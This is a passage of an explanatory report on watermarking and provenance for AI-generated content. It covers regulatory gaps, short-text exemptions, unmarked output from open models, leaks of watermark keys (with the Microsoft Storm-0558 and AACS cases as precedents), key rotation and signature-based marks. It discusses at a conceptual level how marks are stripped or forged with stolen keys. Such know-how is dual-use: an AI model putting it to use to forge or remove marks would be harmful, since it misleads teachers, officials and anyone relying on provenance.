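The same problem appeared early with images. Stable Diffusion, an image model publicly available for download from 2022, came with a program that added an invisible watermark to each finished picture. Users could skip that step, and some programs that other people built around the model had a setting to turn it off. Meta's Stable Signature builds the watermark into the image model, so there is no separate step to skip, but someone who has the model can retrain it to remove the mark.

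The EU AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from the marking duty, but the duty falls on suppliers, and a private user who assembles a system at home is not supplying it to anyone. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the Code proposed model-level marking requirements, and the final version softened them. Young and colleagues expect people to make more and more content offline on their own devices, where marking is hard to secure.

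From January 2027, California will bar sites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't add marks that are permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues say lawmakers have passed technically infeasible requirements, and give this phrase as the example. The problem is more basic for open models, because a user who controls the software can avoid adding the mark in the first place.

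I would call these losses out of scope, because no watermark provider has claimed to mark the output of other people's models. They are no less serious for a teacher or an election official.

Some companies had no marks of their own either, at least before the law required them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), which compared AI companies' practices in July 2025, lists "None found" for two companies. Companies that haven't signed the EU Code, such as xAI, don't get the presumption that their methods are good enough, and the European Commission says national authorities will judge those methods case by case.

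### Text and files that the rules leave out

Under the EU Code, providers don't have to watermark passages under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts, product reviews and text messages are shorter than that. The Code requires a watermark on longer plain text but acknowledges that it may be less reliable, PPC Land reports.

The limit makes sense for a single passage, whose score would be too weak to support an accusation. But if a hundred 50-token posts from one account have an average z-score of 2, their combined z-score is 20. Marking short text therefore helps find automated accounts, and a provider that uses the exemption gives up this means of detection. Anthropic says it marks all text from supported models, which would include short replies.

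The Code usually requires two layers of marking, such as a signed record and a watermark, when one method can't meet the law's requirements alone. Freshfields lists two exceptions where one layer is enough. One is AI inside a closed physical product that the maker controls. The other is plain text, because it can't carry attached data the way a file can. Plain text therefore has no second mark if its watermark is lost, and its watermark is the easiest to lose.

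Rules elsewhere differ even on whether they cover text. According to the policy institute CEPA, California's law covers AI images, video and audio but not text. China requires both visible and hidden labels on all four. South Korea requires clear labels on deepfakes and lets providers choose how to disclose other AI content. A company could follow all these rules and still leave most of its English text unmarked.

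### After the deadline of 2 December

Older systems were exempt from the EU marking duty until 2 December 2026. Anthropic's table from that week lists which of its models are marked, a level of detail few providers give.

A month after OpenAI announced its text mark for EU users, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) wrote in a column that it could not confirm the mark had reached them. This is weak evidence of a delay, because ordinary users can't run the detector and so still can't tell whether the mark is there.

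No regulator or independent researcher appears to have published a check of providers' output since the deadline, which passed only days ago. Checking will become easier after 2 February 2027, when signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields lists options for doing this, including a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector and a public "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use. Until then, anyone checking a suspicious file has to try each company's detector in turn.

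### Have these losses exceeded those from attacks?

Signed records will almost certainly fail through deployment practice. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test dropped the record during an ordinary upload, and people upload files constantly. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes this as incidental destruction, not the work of adversaries. By contrast, the published attacks on marks are mostly laboratory tests on hundreds or thousands of files.

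There is probably more AI text that never had a watermark than text whose watermark somebody deliberately removed. ChatGPT adds no mark to its text by default outside the EU, and much of the world's AI text comes from models or settings that add none. This is an inference from the defaults, because no company has published what share of its text carries a mark.

The answer is less clear for image watermarks. Google marks all of its AI images with a watermark that survives ordinary handling well, so the main gap is pictures from other companies' tools and open models. Nobody seems to have measured how often people use removal tools on real pictures.

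A simple count would also give a birthday card the same weight as a fabricated confession. Most accidental losses probably involve content that nobody would have checked, while people who remove marks on purpose usually choose files where the mark matters. Accidental losses still protect these people, because a missing record arouses no suspicion as long as platforms strip records from everyone's files.

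Platforms could supply much of the missing evidence. Their software can tell whether an uploaded file has a signed record, so they could publish how many files arrive with one and how many of those records they pass on. California will require platforms to keep these records, and to comply they will have to build most of the software needed to count them.

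## Who holds the watermark keys, and what a leak would do

A leaked watermark key would compromise the watermark in every text the provider had ever marked with that key, whereas a platform that strips signed records removes provenance from one file at a time.

Most deployed text schemes use the same key to mark and detect, so someone who stole the key could write text that the detector accepts as watermarked. A stolen key that could only check marks would do much less harm.

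A stolen key would also make watermarks from before the theft unreliable as evidence. A watermark carries no date, so the mark alone can't show whether Claude wrote an essay in March or a thief wrote it in June with a key stolen in May. If a detector finds the mark in 100,000 texts a month and the thief adds 100 forgeries, a platform that only counts AI posts would be off by about 0.1%. But the thief picks the targets, so forgeries could make up a large share of the few texts that lead to disciplinary hearings. People who really had used the model could also blame the leak for the mark.

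If the provider's detector kept accepting a leaked key, forgeries would pass, but if it stopped, all the genuine text marked with that key would look unmarked.

A stolen C2PA signing key does less lasting harm than a stolen watermark key, because revocation and trusted time-stamps can separate forgeries from earlier signatures. For watermarked text, a web archive's copy made before the theft proves that the thief didn't forge an article, but essays and emails rarely have a dated copy like that.

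### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Even the date of a theft can be hard to establish. In May and June 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

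The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign log-in passes, the short records that prove to a mail server who a user is. The key let the group forge passes, which should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that told them apart, so the forged passes also opened company and government mailboxes.

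Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It changed these keys by hand, and stopped changing them altogether after a manual change contributed to a major cloud outage that year. No system alerted staff that an old key was still active. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using an alert its staff had built on detailed logs available only with a premium licence.

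Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography and an insider who took the key when it was made. It later decided an insider was unlikely. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), Microsoft said the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, but it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the report the following March, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft still thought operational errors were the most likely cause, but it did not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key.

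Revocation can't reliably contain the theft of a signing key if no one knows when the key was stolen. If the maker of a signing product lost a key this way, the certificate's issuer would have to guess the date of the theft. Guessing too early would discredit years of genuine files, and guessing too late would let forgeries through.

Microsoft did have some advantages that a watermark provider would lack. Once it revoked the key, its own systems stopped signing with it, so any new pass signed with that key was a forgery. But genuine text marked with a retired watermark key would stay in circulation for years. The intruders also had to present their passes to Microsoft's servers, which left entries in logs. Someone with a stolen watermark key could forge text without ever contacting the provider.

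### The disc-player keys

Some key holders can't keep their keys secret. AACS, the copy-protection system for HD DVD and Blu-ray films, put decryption keys inside every licensed player, including programs that customers ran on their own computers. *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (Sui, 2008), a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that from December 2006, attackers found keys in the memory of computers running these programs. The first were title keys, each of which unlocked one film. In February 2007 the attackers recovered *processing keys*, which a player calculates from its own secret keys and uses to unlock many films.

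*AACS*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why one processing key was so powerful. Every disc the center's researchers had seen listed the same 512 processing keys, and any one of them was enough to decrypt the disc. The system allowed different sets for different discs, which would have forced attackers to extract many keys, but the licensing body hadn't used that feature.

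AACS LA, the licensing body, could have blocked the compromised programs at once, but honest customers would then have been unable to play new films. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), it apparently had the makers issue free updates with new keys instead. The makers also had to restructure their programs so that attackers could not repeat the same extraction. AACS LA announced in April that it had expired the old keys. A new processing key appeared online on 23 May, and AACS LA did not revoke it until 7 September. Manufacturers could get 90 days' notice before a revocation, so the attackers needed much less time than the defenders.

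Revocation protected only new discs. Discs already on sale could not be changed, so the leaked keys still opened them. Sui considered whether a design with *forward secrecy*, the property that a key stolen today doesn't expose older material, could prevent this. It would be hard to achieve, because a legitimate player has to play films from any period. Watermark detectors have a similar problem because they have to recognise text from any past month, so a thief who copies a detector's secrets gets the old keys along with the current one.

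The AACS leak was still milder than a watermark leak would be. The stolen keys let people decrypt films but not produce official discs, because players also checked each title for the licensing body's signature, which was made with a separate key.

### What is public about custody

AI companies run watermark detection on their own servers, which avoids the mistake of giving customers the secret key for that purpose. Google has also built a detection service that other companies' software can use, and has previewed it to partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026).

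A text watermark key is harder to confine than a signing key. A company can keep a signing key inside a hardware device that signs each file on request and never releases the key. Watermarking software has to use its key to score many candidate words for each word of output, so in practice the key, or something just as useful to a forger, probably has to be in the memory of every machine that generates marked text.

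For Claude, some of those machines belong to the cloud companies that also offer the model. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular, which suggests but doesn't prove that it uses one key for everything. The company has not said whether each cloud has a separate key or whether a partner's staff could reach it.

SynthID has spread to more companies. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes the partnership with Nvidia, which began in 2025 with video from Nvidia's Cosmos models. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public detector will soon cover Apple's files too. One website could check every partner's files if the partners all used the same encoder and decoder, each with a different hidden message, or if the site ran several decoders in turn.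 Google has not made clear which it does, or whether partners run the encoder themselves or send their files to Google for marking.

If partners share one encoder, a careless employee at any of them could discredit every partner's marks. As an illustration, if each organisation holding a shared secret had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak over five years would be about 5% with one holder and about 40% with ten.

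Insiders are an obvious risk, as they were in cash-machine fraud, and a text watermark key is very easy to steal. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, the guide to Google's open-source release, recommends a list of 20 to 30 random numbers, which would fit on a slip of paper. It advises developers to give each model its own settings and store them privately, because others may otherwise be able to copy the watermark. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind also described developers adding "their own private key".

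The open release therefore doesn't expose Gemini's key, but it makes each developer responsible for choosing a good one. A developer who copied the key from a published example would have a watermark that anyone could forge. Many routers and firewalls had a similar weakness because they kept their manufacturer's default key.

The best-known attacks on deployed AI watermarks, HiddenLayer's on Amazon's Titan and the disputed one on SynthID in 2026, did not rely on a leaked key, but this is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Microsoft didn't know it had lost its key until a customer complained, and a watermark thief would leave fewer traces. The big providers have published little about how they guard their keys, how often they change them or whether they would announce a theft.

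### Changing the key regularly

A provider that changed its key every month would limit a theft from its marking servers to one month's text. The detector usually doesn't know when the model wrote a passage, though, so after a year it would have to test 12 keys. If each test has a false positive rate of 1% and the tests are independent, the chance that an unmarked text passes at least one is

$$1-0.99^{12}\approx 0.11$$

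To bring the overall false-positive rate back to 1%, each test would have to be about twelve times stricter, which raises the required z-score from about 2.3 to 3.1. A passage that just reached the old threshold would need to be about 80% longer to reach the new one. If scores follow a bell curve, textGrain's detection rate would fall from 80% to about 51% for 200-token psychology passages, and from 95% to about 80% for 400-token passages.

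Monthly keys would also give each mark a rough date. If a text reporting the result of a June election matched the March key, the match would have to be a forgery or a mistake. A forger with the March key could avoid this by writing only about events that had happened by March, but could no longer put a plausible mark on any text.

The detector remains the weak point because it holds all 12 keys, but a provider can run it on a few well-guarded machines, while marking happens on thousands. Changing keys also creates new chances for error, as Microsoft's outage showed. If the marking servers switched to a new key before the detector had it, new text would look unmarked until someone noticed, with no visible outage to alert them.

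Image watermarks are harder still to rotate, because the secret is a pair of trained networks.

The fingerprint store that Gowal and colleagues described for images could also work for text. After a leak, it would let the provider confirm which old texts it had really produced. But the provider would have to keep a fingerprint of every text it generated, and an edited text might no longer match.

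### Marks that anyone can check

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues proposed a scheme that hides a digital signature in the word choices, so no one needs to share the private key. A stolen detector would be useless to a forger, because it would contain only the public key. The provider needs the private key only once per signature, so it could keep it in a hardware device, even when a partner's cloud runs the model.

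It would also become easy to rotate keys and to give each cloud partner its own key. A random text has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so a detector could try 12 public keys, or 12,000, without producing noticeably more false positives.

A watermark that contains a signature needs a long passage and can break easily. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If the software could hide one bit in every two tokens, a reader would need 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, to check the signature. An edit to those words could destroy it unless the scheme added spare bits, which would require even more text. If the private key leaked, marks made before the leak would still have no dates.

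Ordinary digital signatures are designed to fail after any change to the text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, by Huijia Lin, Kameron Shahabi and Min Jae Song (2026), replaces them with signatures that stay valid when a text is close to one the provider signed. Nobody without the secret key should be able to produce a marked text that is far from everything the model wrote. Lin, Shahabi and Song show how to build such a signature from any standard one by adding a hash function that preserves enough information to tell whether two texts are close.

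The word "close" leaves room for small malicious edits like the one behind the false Turing biography. The scheme handles these through a second property, *recoverability*. When the detector finds a mark, it also identifies the original text the suspect one came from. A reader could then compare the two versions and see which words had changed.

This would be the best answer so far to such edits, but it could create a privacy problem. If a user replaced a patient's name before sharing a marked letter, the detector might recover the original name. Access to the detector would then need careful limits, which would make the mark harder for outsiders to check.

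The guarantee also covers only substitutions, where an editor replaces one word with another and everything else stays in place. Deleting the first word of a 200-word text moves every later word up one position, so nearly the whole text counts as changed. Editors often delete and insert words, so a provider would need a version that tolerates both before relying on the scheme for everyday text.
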